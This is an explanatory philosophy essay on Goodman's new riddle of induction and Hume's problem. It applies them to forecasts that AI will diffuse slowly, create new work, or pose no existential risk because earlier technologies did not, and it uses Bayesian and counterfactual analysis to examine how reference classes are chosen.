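# The new riddle of induction and the use of past technologies to forecast AI

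## Why past cases do not say which pattern will continue

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The older problem of induction, which goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, is whether anything justifies such reasoning. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the new riddle of induction in the mid-twentieth century. Even if it is reasonable to expect past patterns to continue, any set of past cases fits many patterns, which lead to different predictions about the next case. The riddle is which of these patterns we should expect to continue.

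The riddle bears on forecasts about AI because so many of them lean on earlier technologies. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on a paper and book project with Sayash Kapoor, asks how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold, and the answer is "over decades". Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton, and the magazine Prospect reports the comparison that goes with their view: AI will be as transformative as electricity or the internet. The historical part of the argument comes to something like this:

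1. Earlier general-purpose technologies (ones with uses across most of the economy, such as electricity) took decades to change the economy.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. So AI will take decades to change the economy.

This is the slow-diffusion claim. Narayanan and Kapoor support it with more than the list above, including a theory of how innovations spread, but the historical argument can be judged separately.

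Lines 1 and 2 could both be true while line 3 is false, because a general-purpose technology could spread in three years without contradiction. The step to line 3 is therefore inductive. A defender could try to close the gap by rewriting line 1 as "all general-purpose technologies take decades", and then line 3 would follow. But the rewritten line already covers AI, and its only historical support is the same handful of earlier cases, so accepting it requires the same inductive step from those cases to AI.

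### Hume's dilemma

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume asked what justifies inferring from past cases to new ones. He used the example of bread. The bread a person ate in the past was nourishing, so they expect today's loaf, which has the same colour and texture, to be nourishing too. Hume accepted this expectation, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he wanted to know what reasoning leads from the old loaves to the new one.

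The missing premise seems to be that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, a principle philosophers call the uniformity of nature. Hume argued that nobody can establish it, because there are only two kinds of argument for it and both fail.

The first kind is demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, whose conclusions nobody can deny without contradiction. Demonstration cannot rule out a change in the course of nature, because supposing such a change involves no contradiction. A person can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire. The second kind is reasoning from experience. The obvious argument here is that relying on past patterns will keep working because it has worked well so far, but this assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

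The dilemma is often summarised in textbooks, nearly correctly, as saying that a deductive defence of induction fails and an inductive one is circular. Henderson points out in *The Problem of Induction* that a deductive argument may have premises drawn from observation, and then its conclusion need not be a necessary truth. For example, someone could deduce that nature is uniform from a suitable premise about how the world works. Henderson therefore takes the first half of the dilemma to rule out all reasoning that makes no appeal to observation, and the second half to rule out every argument that does, deductive or not. The deduction of uniformity falls under the second half, because its premise needs support from experience, which makes the defence circular. A more promising defence might show by pure reason that the next loaf will *probably* nourish, even if it cannot show that it will.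 Several philosophers have tried to build such an argument, and whether any has succeeded is still disputed.

Hume thought that people make inductions out of habit, which he called custom. After seeing two things occur together often enough, they come to expect one when they see the other. Hume still made inductions himself. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out, his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) includes eight rules for judging causes and effects.

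Hume's dilemma doesn't help anyone choose between forecasts about AI, because it applies equally to all of them. It applies to the claim that AI will diffuse slowly, to the forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2030, and even to everyday expectations, such as that breakfast will be nourishing. Anyone who rejects one forecast because "you can't infer the future from the past" has to reject them all, and then has no basis for forecasting.

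### Green and grue

Goodman thought the guarantee Hume failed to find was neither available nor needed. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman 1983), based on lectures from 1953, he compares induction with deduction. People justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by showing that they agree with the deductions people accept on reflection. When a rule and an accepted inference conflict, people either change the rule or reject the inference. Goodman considered this circularity harmless and saw no reason to hold induction to a higher standard. The task is then to describe how good predictions differ from bad ones.

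On this view, Hume was right to look at habits but described them too loosely, because only some regularities lead people to expect more of the same. Goodman gave his audience an example of one that does not. Every word they had heard so far came before the lecture's final sentence. That regularity had no exceptions, but it was useless for predicting the end of the lecture, and nobody would conclude from it that every word still to come would also precede the final sentence.

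That example is easy to dismiss, since everyone knows that lectures end, so Goodman built a harder one around an invented predicate, "grue". A predicate is a word or phrase, like "green" or "took decades to spread", that is true of some things and false of others. The definition of "grue" uses a time *t* that is still in the future, such as the end of 2030. A thing is grue if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colours swapped.

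| Predicate | True of a thing examined before *t* if it is | True of any other thing if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Green | green | green |
| Blue | blue | blue |
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |

Suppose that all the emeralds examined so far were green. (Strictly, a stone must be green to count as an emerald. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, mentions this but ignores it for the sake of tradition, which seems right.) Each of these emeralds was examined before *t*, so each was also grue. If they support "all emeralds are green", they appear to support "all emeralds are grue" equally, and neither generalization has an exception among them.

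The two generalizations make the same prediction about any emerald examined before the end of 2030, but different predictions about one first examined in 2031. That emerald will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue, because a grue stone not examined before *t* is blue by definition. Both generalizations can be true only if no emeralds remain to be examined after *t*. With a different definition, the same thousand stones would "support" a prediction that the next emerald will be red, or square.

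The same problem can arise from the subject of a generalization instead of its predicate. Goodman defined "emeruby" to apply to emeralds examined for colour before *t* and to rubies not examined before *t*. Every emeruby examined so far has been green. Someone who projects that regularity will expect green rubies in 2031, even though "green" is an ordinary word and only the class of objects is odd. Most historical forecasts resemble this version more closely, because the outcome ("spread slowly") tends to be ordinary and the doubtful part is the group of cases to which the forecaster has added AI.

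Grue emeralds need not turn from green to blue at the end of 2030, though the definition is often misread that way. An emerald that a jeweller examined in 2020 is grue because it is green and was examined in time, and it stays both green and grue in 2040 without changing. An emerald first examined in 2031 is grue only if it is blue, and it may have been blue for millions of years. Goodman later corrected the misreading in print. It makes the riddle look easier than it is, because a hypothesis that required stones to change colour could be dismissed on the grounds that stones don't do that. The actual hypothesis is only that the stones people have not examined differ from the ones they have. Similarly, a rival to the slow-diffusion claim is compatible with the history of electricity and requires only that AI turn out to be unlike electricity in the relevant respect.

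### The reply that grue mentions a date

Most people first object to "grue" because its definition includes a date. They suggest allowing induction only with predicates, such as "green", whose definitions don't include one.

Goodman answers that whether a predicate contains a date depends on which words a person starts with. Imagine people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. They would have to define a green thing as one that either was examined before *t* and is grue, or was not examined before *t* and is bleen, as the table shows. Because this definition mentions a time, "green" seems contrived to them, while "grue" seems simple. If they apply in good faith the rule "never project a predicate whose definition mentions a time", they will reject "green".

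One could reply by distinguishing words that *do* mention a time from words that *could* be defined using one. Speaks (2006) raises this distinction in *Goodman's new riddle of induction* and notes that every predicate could be defined using a time. The rule therefore has to be about words that do mention one. It then needs a reason for treating English as the standard, and insisting that "green" is the basic word assumes the answer.

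The philosopher Richard Swinburne gave a better version of the reply. A person can tell that a stone is green by looking at it, without knowing the date, but to tell that it is grue they must also know whether it was examined before *t*. This seems to be a real difference between the two words rather than an accident of English, and it may be enough to answer the riddle for emeralds.

Checking whether a category depends on a date helps much less with technology forecasts than with colors such as green and "grue". Nobody can tell by looking that a technology took decades to change the economy, and historians need dates even to state it. Some categories that depend on dates are also sound. A surveyor is right to check for lead paint in American houses built before 1978, because the United States banned the paint for household use that year. A forecaster who says "technologies since the internet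 spread faster" also uses a date, but that alone does not show whether the category is arbitrary or reflects a real difference.

### Two arguments with the same form

Speaks illustrates Goodman's point by comparing the two emerald arguments. The first has a thousand premises, such as "emerald 1 is green" and "emerald 2 is green", and the conclusion "all emeralds are green". The second replaces "green" with "grue" throughout. The arguments have the same form, but the first is good and the second is terrible.

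Deduction does not have this problem. "All Fs are G; this is an F; so this is G" is valid whatever F and G stand for, including "emeruby" and "grue", so people can check a deduction by its form without knowing anything about the subject. But both emerald arguments have the inductive form "all observed Fs have been G, so all Fs are G", so a test that inspects only the form must pass both or fail both. If it passes both, it allows contradictory predictions about the emeralds of 2031 and, by similar constructions, about anything else. If it fails both, it rejects every induction of this form. A test that separates good inductions from bad ones must therefore take account of what F and G are.

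Assuming that nature is uniform does not help. Even if someone had fully answered Hume and we knew that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, we would still need to know in what respects they do. If the emeralds of 2031 are green like the old ones, they are not grue as the old ones were, and to be grue they would have to be a different colour. Nature has to be uniform in some respects and not in others, and the principle of uniformity does not specify which.

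An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the whole business look less like a word game by comparing it with drawing a curve through data points: however many points there are, many different curves pass through all of them. Here is a small invented case. Three technologies, numbered 1, 2 and 3, each took 30 years to spread. The flat line *y* = 30 fits the record perfectly. So does

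*y* = 30 + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

for any number *c* whatsoever, because the added part is zero when *x* is 1, 2 or 3. For the fourth technology the three brackets multiply to 6, so the formula gives 30 + 6*c* years. With *c* = −4 that is 6 years, and with *c* = 5 it is 60. A fourth data point would eliminate all but one of these curves, but adding another bracket produces a new family that fits all four points and disagrees about the fifth. Most people would prefer the flat line, and they may well be right, but the preference does not come from the data, which every one of the curves fits exactly.

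Philosophers disagree about what Goodman's argument shows. Its usual target is Carl Hempel's attempt to define confirmation as a formal relation between sentences, much like logical consequence. Boyce, in *On the Equivalence of Goodman’s and Hempel’s Paradoxes*, argues that grue does Hempel's theory no more damage than a puzzle Hempel already knew about. In that puzzle, a sheet of white paper confirms that all ravens are black, because it is a non-black thing that is not a raven, and "all non-black things are non-ravens" is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black". Roberts goes further and holds that all predicates are equal for the purposes of induction, so the fault in the grue argument must lie somewhere other than in the word "grue". At the other extreme, the philosopher of science John Norton denies that induction has any universal rules. But even Roberts starts from the point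 that matters most for forecasting, which is that past observations contain indefinitely many patterns and it is logically impossible for all of them to continue.

### Projectibility comes in degrees

Goodman called a generalization projectible when its observed cases support expectations about unobserved ones, and the word applies to categories as well. It is tempting to picture a list of approved predicates, with "green" on it and "grue" off it. Hilary Putnam, in a foreword to the 1983 edition of Goodman's book, read the argument differently. On Putnam's reading the riddle shows that inductive logic is not formal in the way that deductive logic is, but it does not call for a ban on odd predicates. What it calls for is an order of priority among them, so that projectibility is a matter of more and less, and a low-ranked predicate may still be the right one to project in special circumstances.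 Goodman's text supports this. Goodman sorted hypotheses into projectible, non-projectible and unprojectible, but called the sorting "gross and tentative" and added that hypotheses in the same group may differ greatly in degree, and that indirect evidence can raise or lower the degree. (Goodman's own proposal for the ranking, entrenchment, relies on how often people have projected a predicate before.)

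In some circumstances, it is reasonable to project "grue" rather than "green". A dealer with a sack of mixed stones tells a buyer that the green ones will go on the table before noon and the blue ones afterwards. All morning the buyer sees green stones. With *t* set at noon, the buyer should expect the rest of the stones to be grue, not green. Moreland (2022) argues in *On Projecting Grue* that nobody can rule out projecting "grue" before knowing the situation, and that questions about projectibility are really questions about the ways in which a sample is random. In this example, the buyer knew that the morning sample was not random with respect to colour.

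There might be a good reason to separate AI from every earlier technology, so a critic can't refute a forecast just by calling its category "grue-like" for doing so. An ordinary-sounding category such as "general-purpose technology" needs justification too. The critic and the forecaster both need to explain why the cases they have grouped together should be alike in the respect they are predicting.

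### What a forecaster has already decided

Forecasters call the set of past cases to which they assign a new case its reference class. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the new one. For example, a city council takes the outside view if it predicts the cost of a new tram line from what earlier lines ended up costing, rather than from its own engineers' estimate.

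The outside view still requires the kind of judgement that Goodman's riddle demands, although the forecaster can seem to be only counting. Roberts describes the inference it uses, called statistical syllogism: most Fs are G; *x* is an F; so *x* is more likely to be G than not. Roberts considers this a good form of argument, and it seems to be one. But a forecaster who uses it to reason from old technologies to AI has to make three decisions that counting cannot settle.

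A forecaster has to choose which reference class, F, to put AI in. AI is a general-purpose technology, software that people can reach through phones they already own, and a product of the twenty-first century, among many other things. Each description puts it in a different class, and the base rate may differ from class to class.

The premise "most Fs are G" also depends on projection, because the forecaster has counted only past Fs. If most earlier general-purpose technologies took decades, it does not follow that most general-purpose technologies do, since the class includes AI and whatever comes after it. Treating the count as a fact about the whole class extends it to unexamined cases, as when we infer from the emeralds examined so far that all emeralds are green.

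After calculating a base rate from past technologies, a forecaster still has to decide whether to apply it to AI, because specific knowledge about a case can defeat an inference from its class. In Roberts's example, if most Swedes are socialists, then a Swede named Petersen probably is too, unless we know that Petersen belongs to the Stockholm Ayn Rand Society. A forecaster who keeps the base rate for AI has judged that nothing known about AI defeats the inference in the same way.

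The riddle is not a reason to give up the outside view, because it applies equally to the engineers' estimate, which relies on induction from how soil, steel and contractors have behaved before. But when a forecaster presents a base rate as if it involved no choice about which pattern to project, nobody can examine that choice.

Besides the slow-diffusion claim, two other common forecasts about AI have this structure. One is the job-replacement claim, that AI will lead to enough new work because earlier labour-saving technologies did. Virk (2026), in *Will AI Take All Of Our Jobs*, comes close to this claim by calling mass unemployment from AI a myth. Virk grants that AI will remove some jobs, but argues from technology in general that it improves productivity and reallocates work, which people who believe the myth ignore. Watkins (2026), in *Will AI really wipe out all our jobs?*, observes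 that new technologies have always brought fears of mass unemployment and asks whether those fears are overdone. Here the reference class is past fears rather than past machines, so a forecaster could accept one pattern and doubt the other.

The survival claim is that AI is very unlikely to end civilization because no earlier technology has. It is the simplest of the three claims, with the largest class (every technology so far) and a perfect record. It is easy to confuse with a more careful position such as Narayanan's, which is that there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks from AI but "we're on track". Someone could dispute that judgement by examining the preparations, whereas the survival claim rests only on the record of past technologies.

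## State the pattern exactly and write down its rivals

All three claims are too vague to judge. For example, "Earlier labour-saving technologies led to enough new work" leaves open which technologies count, how much work is enough, and how long people had to wait for it. So the first step is to restate each claim, specifying the category of past cases, the outcome, the measure of that outcome, and the period. The table shows one way to do this, though a forecaster could defend other entries.

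| | Slow-diffusion claim | Job-replacement claim | Survival claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | General-purpose technologies | Labour-saving technologies | All technologies |
| Outcome | Slow economic change | Enough new work | Civilization continues |
| Measure | Productivity across the economy | Share of working-age adults with a job | Whether large organized societies still exist |
| Period | From first commercial use until productivity rises | Twenty years from wide use | From invention to the present |

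What the history shows can depend on how the pattern is stated, including the period it covers. Suppose a weaver lost a trade to the power loom and never found another, but the weaver's grandchildren all found good jobs on the railways. The loom ruined this family if the period is twenty years, but did them no lasting harm if it is sixty. A forecaster who hasn't fixed the period in advance can pick whichever result suits the forecast.

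The next step is to write down at least two other generalizations that fit every past case but differ from the claim about AI. Assume for the moment that the record on jobs is perfect, so that enough new work appeared after every labour-saving technology so far. The plain pattern is that enough new work appears after any labour-saving technology. Here are two rivals:

- The 2022 rival: enough new work appears after labour-saving technologies that came into use before 2022, but not after later ones.
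- The new-tasks rival: enough new work appears as long as people can do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines can, but not otherwise.

The 2022 rival works like grue. Someone could write it without knowing anything about looms or labour markets, and could just as easily choose another year or replace the year with the name "AI". Writing the new-tasks rival requires some idea of how the plain pattern came about. A power loom could weave but could not keep the mill's accounts or drive its carts, so a mill that sold more cloth had to hire people for that work.

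If that was true of every earlier labour-saving technology, it is a constant feature, meaning that every past case shares it, and we cannot tell from the record whether the pattern depends on it. Another constant feature is that people operated every earlier technology. AI may lack both features, at least in part.

### Why a perfect record can leave the odds unchanged

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two hypotheses *A* and *B* and some evidence *E*, it gives

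P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

The last bracket is the odds between the hypotheses before the evidence. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. If both make it equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose, as an invented example about jobs, that enough new work appeared after each of twelve past technologies, and that AI can do the new tasks as well and as cheaply as people can. The table compares the plain pattern with the new-tasks rival and with a third hypothesis, that there is no pattern and each technology has an even chance of being followed by enough new work.

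| Hypothesis | Chance of enough new work after each past technology | Chance after AI | Probability before the record | Probability after the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pattern | 90% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| New-tasks rival | 90% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| No pattern | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

If the cases are independent, the plain pattern and the new-tasks rival each give the whole record a probability of 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 0.28. The coin-toss hypothesis gives it only about 0.0002. The record is therefore strong evidence that there is *some* pattern, but it doesn't change the odds between the plain pattern and the new-tasks rival, which remain 4 to 1.

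This forecaster should give a probability of 78% that enough new work will appear after AI (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, ignoring the coin toss). A second forecaster used the same record and also made no arithmetic mistakes, but began with 10% on the plain pattern and 40% on the rival. This second forecaster ends with 20% and 80%, and should give a probability of 42%.

In the table, the plain pattern gained forty percentage points and the rival only ten, but the bigger gain is no extra reason to prefer the plain pattern. Sober derives the general result for emeralds in *No Model, No Inference*. When "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply the observations, the observations confirm both, and the green hypothesis gains more only if it was more probable to begin with.

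Fitting the evidence is a weak achievement. Dagli's overview of inductive logic gives the example of Mercury's orbit, which general relativity predicts. "General relativity is true and there is life on Mars" predicts the orbit equally well, so the orbit raises the probability of that statement too, even though it is no evidence of life on Mars. The record also contains no test of the plain pattern's prediction about machines that can do the new tasks as well as people.

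To change the odds, a forecaster needs a case for which the hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose historians found one technology that could do the new tasks as well as people could, and enough new work appeared anyway. The likelihood ratio for that case would be 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, and the odds would rise from 4:1 to 12:1. That case would separate the two hypotheses more than the other twelve did together. The nearest real example may be horses, which found little new work after tractors and lorries took over their old work. This example favours the other hypothesis, but horses differ from human workers in too many ways for it to deserve full weight.

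### Where the first odds come from

If the record cannot determine the odds between two hypotheses that fit it equally well, we need another basis for them. Many people would appeal to simplicity. Sober denies that simplicity is ever a reason in itself, and argues that only an assumption about the process that produced the observations can favour green over grue.

Sober's illustration is an urn of 1,000 balls, which somebody filled by drawing at random from a source that was half red and half green. Suppose a person takes out 250 balls, leaves them out, and finds that all of them are green. The claim that all 1,000 balls are green has become more probable than it was, because 250 chances to refute it have passed. But the next ball still has a 50% chance of being green, because each ball got its colour separately. (In Sober's own version the person puts each ball back. The chance of green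 then does rise somewhat, because the same ball can come up twice, so the example works better if the balls stay out.)

If the person did not know how the urn was filled, 250 green balls in a row would reasonably suggest that somebody had filled it with green ones. The two situations differ only in what the person believes about the process. Sober suggests that we expect the next emerald to be green because we think emeralds share a microstructure that determines their colour. The equivalent for the job-replacement claim would be an explanation of why new work appeared after looms and tractors. Someone could then check whether that explanation also applies to AI.

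Neth's *Random Emeralds* shows how strongly one such assumption can favour green over grue. Suppose that people examine emeralds in a random order, and that a stone's colour has nothing to do with when they examine it. Then every ordering of a given set of colours is equally probable. Take four emeralds, and suppose that every number of green ones from zero to four is equally probable. "All green" then has a probability of 1/5. A grue hypothesis on which the first two are green and the last two blue has a probability of only 1/30, because exactly two stones must be green, which has a probability of 1/5, and the colours must come up in one particular order out of six. "All green" is therefore six times as probable as the grue hypothesis before anyone has looked at a stone, and it still is after the first two turn out green. With twenty emeralds and a switch to blue after the fifth, the probability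 of the grue hypothesis cannot be higher than 1 in 15,504.

This seems a good reason to dismiss grue, and it doesn't depend on which colour words a person grew up with. It doesn't contradict Sober, since random sampling is an assumption about the process. But it fails when the order is not random. Neth's examples are a shady broker who chooses which stones to show, and a mine where the green emeralds lie nearer the surface.

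Technologies don't arrive in a random order. AI came after power stations and computers because it needed them, and whatever delayed it may also make it different. A forecaster can still dismiss the 2022 rival if the date doesn't stand for any real change. But Neth's calculation gives no reason to dismiss a rival in which the date does stand for one, and it doesn't count against the new-tasks rival.

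### Jackson's condition

In 1975 the philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a condition that people can apply without assigning probabilities. Suppose every observed case has feature H and the new case lacks it. Under Jackson's condition, we should not project a property from the observed cases to the new one if we know that the observed cases would not have had the property without H.

For example, suppose every lobster a diner has seen was red, but the diner knows that those lobsters would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. So the diner shouldn't expect lobsters in the sea to be red.

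In the case of emeralds, H is "examined before *t*". A green emerald in a jeweller's tray would still have been green if nobody had examined it. It would not have been grue, because an unexamined green stone is bleen. People can therefore project "green", but not "grue", to the unexamined emeralds. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, stresses that this difference is one of fact. Goodman showed that whether a definition mentions a time depends on the language, but what would have happened to an emerald is the same whichever language is used to describe it.

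We can use the same question to tell which features of past technologies mattered. If the power loom had come into use after 2022, with everything else about it and its economy the same, enough new work would presumably still have appeared, since a date does nothing by itself. But if power looms could also have kept the accounts, driven the carts and sold the cloth, all for less than a clerk's wage, it is much less clear that mills would have hired anyone. Similarly, if electricity was slow to change the economy because people had to learn how to rearrange their factories, motors that could plan the rearrangement themselves would probably have changed it sooner.

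Jackson's condition has two weaknesses for this purpose. It blocks a projection only when someone *knows* that the old cases would have turned out differently, so a forecaster who has never thought about the matter may still make the projection. It also fails to rule out odd categories such as "emerose", which covers examined emeralds and unexamined roses. An examined emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, so the condition lets people project green onto unexamined roses.

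Jackson and Robert Pargetter changed the condition in 1980 to deal with such problems. In their version, a person needs reason to believe that the old cases would still have both had the property and belonged to the category without H. An emerald that nobody had examined would not have been an emerose, so the projection fails.

The change also moves the burden of proof. Under the 1975 condition, critics of the job-replacement claim have to know that the loom's history would have gone differently, while under the 1980 condition, defenders of the claim need a reason to think that it would have gone the same way. The later condition seems better for deciding whether to rely on a forecast, because it doesn't let a claim stand just because critics know too little to challenge it.

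### Constant features as a fault in the sample

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats the riddle as a fault in sampling. On this view, a sample misleads if the observed cases had the property because of something that other members of the category lack. Statisticians call that a confounding factor. A pollster who telephones homes at midday learns about people who are home at that hour, and ten thousand more midday calls won't change that. In the same way, a historian who adds a thirteenth or a thirtieth technology that people operated learns nothing more about technologies that operate themselves. So the large class behind the survival claim is weaker evidence than it looks.

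One might object that Godfrey-Smith's standard is too strict. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen thousands of crows, all black because their feathers contained plenty of melanin. A few albino crows lack melanin, so the sample was faulty by that standard, although the birdwatcher did nothing wrong.

Warren distinguishes warrant that depends on what a person has reason to believe from warrant that depends on how things actually are. Jackson's condition concerns what people know about the counterfactual (the claim about what would have happened), while Godfrey-Smith's concerns whether it is true. So when judging forecasters, we can excuse one who had no way of knowing that the past cases were special, but anyone who has to act on the forecast still needs to ask whether they were.

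### When a grue-like projection is right

A generalization that changes its prediction at some date can be the right one to project, as with the dealer's sack of stones. *The Problem of Grue Isn't* (Briggs 2015) gives the example of someone who picks a maple leaf every day from July onwards and has so far picked only green ones. These leaves fit both "all the leaves I pick will be green" and "the leaves I pick before 10 October will be green and the later ones will be red". The second generalization has the form of grue, and it is the one to project if its date is roughly right.

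Jackson's condition gives the correct answer for the leaves. If the person had picked the July leaves in November, the leaves would have been red, so "green" does not carry over to November. They would still have fitted the odd generalization.

Briggs concludes that grue was never a problem, because we expect emeralds to stay green and leaves to turn red once we understand the causes. This is too quick, because people know what happens to leaves from earlier autumns, and learning from those autumns meant choosing which pattern to project. The example does show that a prediction isn't contrived merely because it changes partway through. A forecaster might predict, for instance, that new work will keep appearing until machines can do the new tasks, and then stop. But no earlier technology provides a precedent for that change, as earlier autumns do for leaves, so the forecaster has to support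 the causal claim in some other way.

### Every new case is unprecedented in some respect

A defender of past patterns could object that this makes them too easy to reject. Electricity was unlike steam, and computers were unlike both, so a critic in 1900 or 1950 could have pointed to a feature that every earlier technology had and the new one lacked. If novelty were enough to block a projection, we could never use past technologies to forecast a new one.

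The novelty of a case is not enough reason to doubt that a pattern will hold for it. Roberts gives the example of meeting an unfamiliar cat in the street. Most cats like to have their ears scratched, so it is reasonable to expect that this one will too. The neighbourhood might be full of people who adopt disturbed cats that hate being touched, but that possibility is a reason to hold back only if there is evidence for it.

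A difference between AI and earlier technologies is relevant if there is some reason to think that the past outcome depended on the feature AI lacks. Looms, for example, left some tasks for people to do, which is part of the usual explanation of why mills kept hiring. There is no such reason to think that the length of a technology's name affects jobs, so it is irrelevant that "AI" has only two letters. The critic has to give a reason and show that AI really lacks the feature. If AI lacks it only partly, because it can do some of the new tasks but not others, the past pattern may still hold for part of the economy.

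Even if every earlier technology had the feature, the reason could come from the history of a single technology, where the feature may have varied between tasks, firms or countries. If hiring continued in the jobs that machines could not do and stopped in the ones they could, that would be some evidence that the pattern depended on this difference.

### When people dispute the counterfactual

Jackson's condition gives an answer only if people can agree about what would have happened. Warren discusses an objection by the philosopher Adina Roskies, who points out that a believer in grue could say that a green emerald would have been blue if nobody had examined it. Nobody can check a stone's color without examining it, so any claim to know otherwise seems to assume that green is the right pattern.

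Warren replies that we know the counterfactual from a large theory of minerals and light, not from the emerald induction alone. People accept that theory because it explains many other things. Someone who insists that looking at a stone determines its colour has to reject much of that theory too.

This reply seems right about emeralds, but it is less helpful for technology, because no theory of employment is as secure as the physics of colour. Economists could disagree about whether enough new work would have appeared after the loom if machines could have done all the new tasks more cheaply. One might say no, while another might say that people would still have worked wherever machines outmatched them least, although perhaps at very low wages. They could also disagree about what to hold fixed in the imagined case, such as the price of cloth or who owned the looms.

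Warren responds to a version of that last problem from Christopher Dorst. Philosophers usually judge a counterfactual by considering the possible situation most similar to the real one, and Dorst argues that a grue speaker would judge similarity differently. Warren replies that such a speaker has changed the meaning of "would". That reply doesn't apply to the two economists, because they speak the same language and disagree about how an economy works.

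*Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue* (Schramm 2014) helps explain how these two economists could draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Schramm argues that anyone who accepts an observed emerald as evidence of greenness already accepts that it would have been green if unobserved. The same emerald cannot also count as evidence of grueness, because a grue emerald would have been blue if unobserved. The observations can therefore confirm at most one of the two hypotheses, and which one depends on the counterfactual the observer accepts. Similarly, the loom confirms the plain pattern for an economist who thinks enough work would have appeared even if people had not been better at the new tasks. For the other economist, it confirms only that new work appears while people are better at the new tasks.

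*Goodman's Paradox* (1981), a dissertation on the riddle, calls a dispute local if both sides accept some empirical knowledge that they can use to settle it, and global if they dispute every piece of evidence. No argument will settle a global dispute, so the two sides can only wait. The economists' dispute about jobs looks local. They could agree to look at occupations that appeared in recent decades and check whether employers stopped hiring for them once software could do the work more cheaply. Until they do, a forecaster who relies on the twelve past technologies should give both the 78% and the 42%, and say which starting odds led to each.

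## Check whether the category has worked in earlier predictions

Goodman's own answer to the riddle was to prefer the hypothesis whose predicates people have relied on more in their actual predictions. This doesn't require anyone to agree about what would have happened after the loom. People have used "green" to predict the colours of unseen things for thousands of years, and hardly anybody has predicted anything with "grue". Goodman called this difference entrenchment.

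### How Goodman measures entrenchment

People project a hypothesis, in Goodman's sense, when they adopt it after finding that some of its cases fit but before checking the others. If a cook cuts open ten ripe avocados, finds them all green inside, and concludes that ripe avocados are green inside, she has projected the predicates "ripe avocado" and "green". If she only remarks that an avocado is green, she has used the word "green" without projecting it. A predicate becomes more entrenched each time people project it.

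This distinction matters for the slow-diffusion claim because the phrase "general-purpose technology" can appear in hundreds of histories and still have been used in few predictions. A historian who uses it to explain why electricity spread slowly makes it more familiar but no more entrenched, whereas an economist who used it in 1995 to predict how long the internet would take to spread did make it more entrenched.

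Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, stresses that entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out, rather than to the word. Predictions that Germans made with "grün" therefore count towards the entrenchment of "green". If a consultant coins "platform innovations" for exactly the technologies that economists call general-purpose, the new phrase gets the old one's whole record of predictions. But a forecaster who keeps the old phrase and changes which technologies it covers is using a different class, and can't claim that record.

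Goodman only compares hypotheses that fit at least one known case, have no known counterexample, and still have cases left to check. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both qualify. Two such hypotheses conflict if they make incompatible predictions about some case. One is better entrenched if either its subject or its predicate has a much longer record than its rival's, and its other part has a record at least as long. The better entrenched hypothesis overrides its rival unless it conflicts with one that is even better entrenched.

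"All emeralds are green" overrides "all emeralds are grue" because the subjects are the same and people have projected "green" more often than "grue". The rule also works when the odd term is the subject. "All rubies are red" overrides "all emerubies are green", which predicts green rubies, because people have projected "ruby" far more often than "emeruby".

This defines Goodman's three groups of hypotheses precisely. A hypothesis is projectible if every eligible hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. It is unprojectible if a conflicting hypothesis overrides it. When two hypotheses conflict and nothing overrides either, both are non-projectible, and a person should wait for more evidence before relying on one.

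A category with no record of its own can inherit some entrenchment. Suppose someone takes a new bag from a stack, draws five marbles, and finds them all red. Nobody has made a prediction about "marbles in this bag" before. But people may have opened many other bags from the stack and learned to expect that each will hold marbles of a single colour. Goodman calls "bag from this stack" a parent predicate of "marble in this bag", because it applies to collections of marbles, including the contents of the new bag. In the same way, "uniform in colour" is a parent of "red". The record of the parents supports the prediction that the sixth marble will be red.

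Dorst mentions another of Goodman's examples, in which the first few men someone meets in a room are all third sons. This gives almost no reason to expect the next man to be one. The idea of parent predicates helps explain why this case differs from the marbles, since nobody has found that men in the same room tend to share a birth order.

Inheritance is useful for AI because many of its categories are new. "AI agents" has a short record in predictions, but it falls under "kind of business software", which has a longer one. If a given kind of business software has usually spread at a similar pace across industries, then the pace at which banks adopt AI agents is some evidence of how fast insurers will.

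### Objections to the theory

Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that the theory does not solve the riddle, and gave counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to vital parts of it. Goodman later replaced the original set of rules with the single comparison described above. But the argument continued, and Dorst mentions a series of attacks by Zabludowski between 1974 and 1982, which Goodman and Joseph Ullian answered.

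Whether or not the particular counterexamples succeed, Goodman's rule faces a difficulty when ordinary categories conflict. Suppose every child a doctor has treated for a certain fever recovered, while every patient with a certain heart defect who caught it died. The next patient with the fever is a child with the defect. Doctors have long made predictions with both categories, so neither hypothesis overrides the other, and Goodman's rule gives no prediction. That seems right, but it means the rule doesn't help in the cases where people most want help. Similarly, if software spreads in a few years while general-purpose technologies take decades, a forecaster may not be able to use entrenchment to choose which record to apply to AI, because both categories are familiar.

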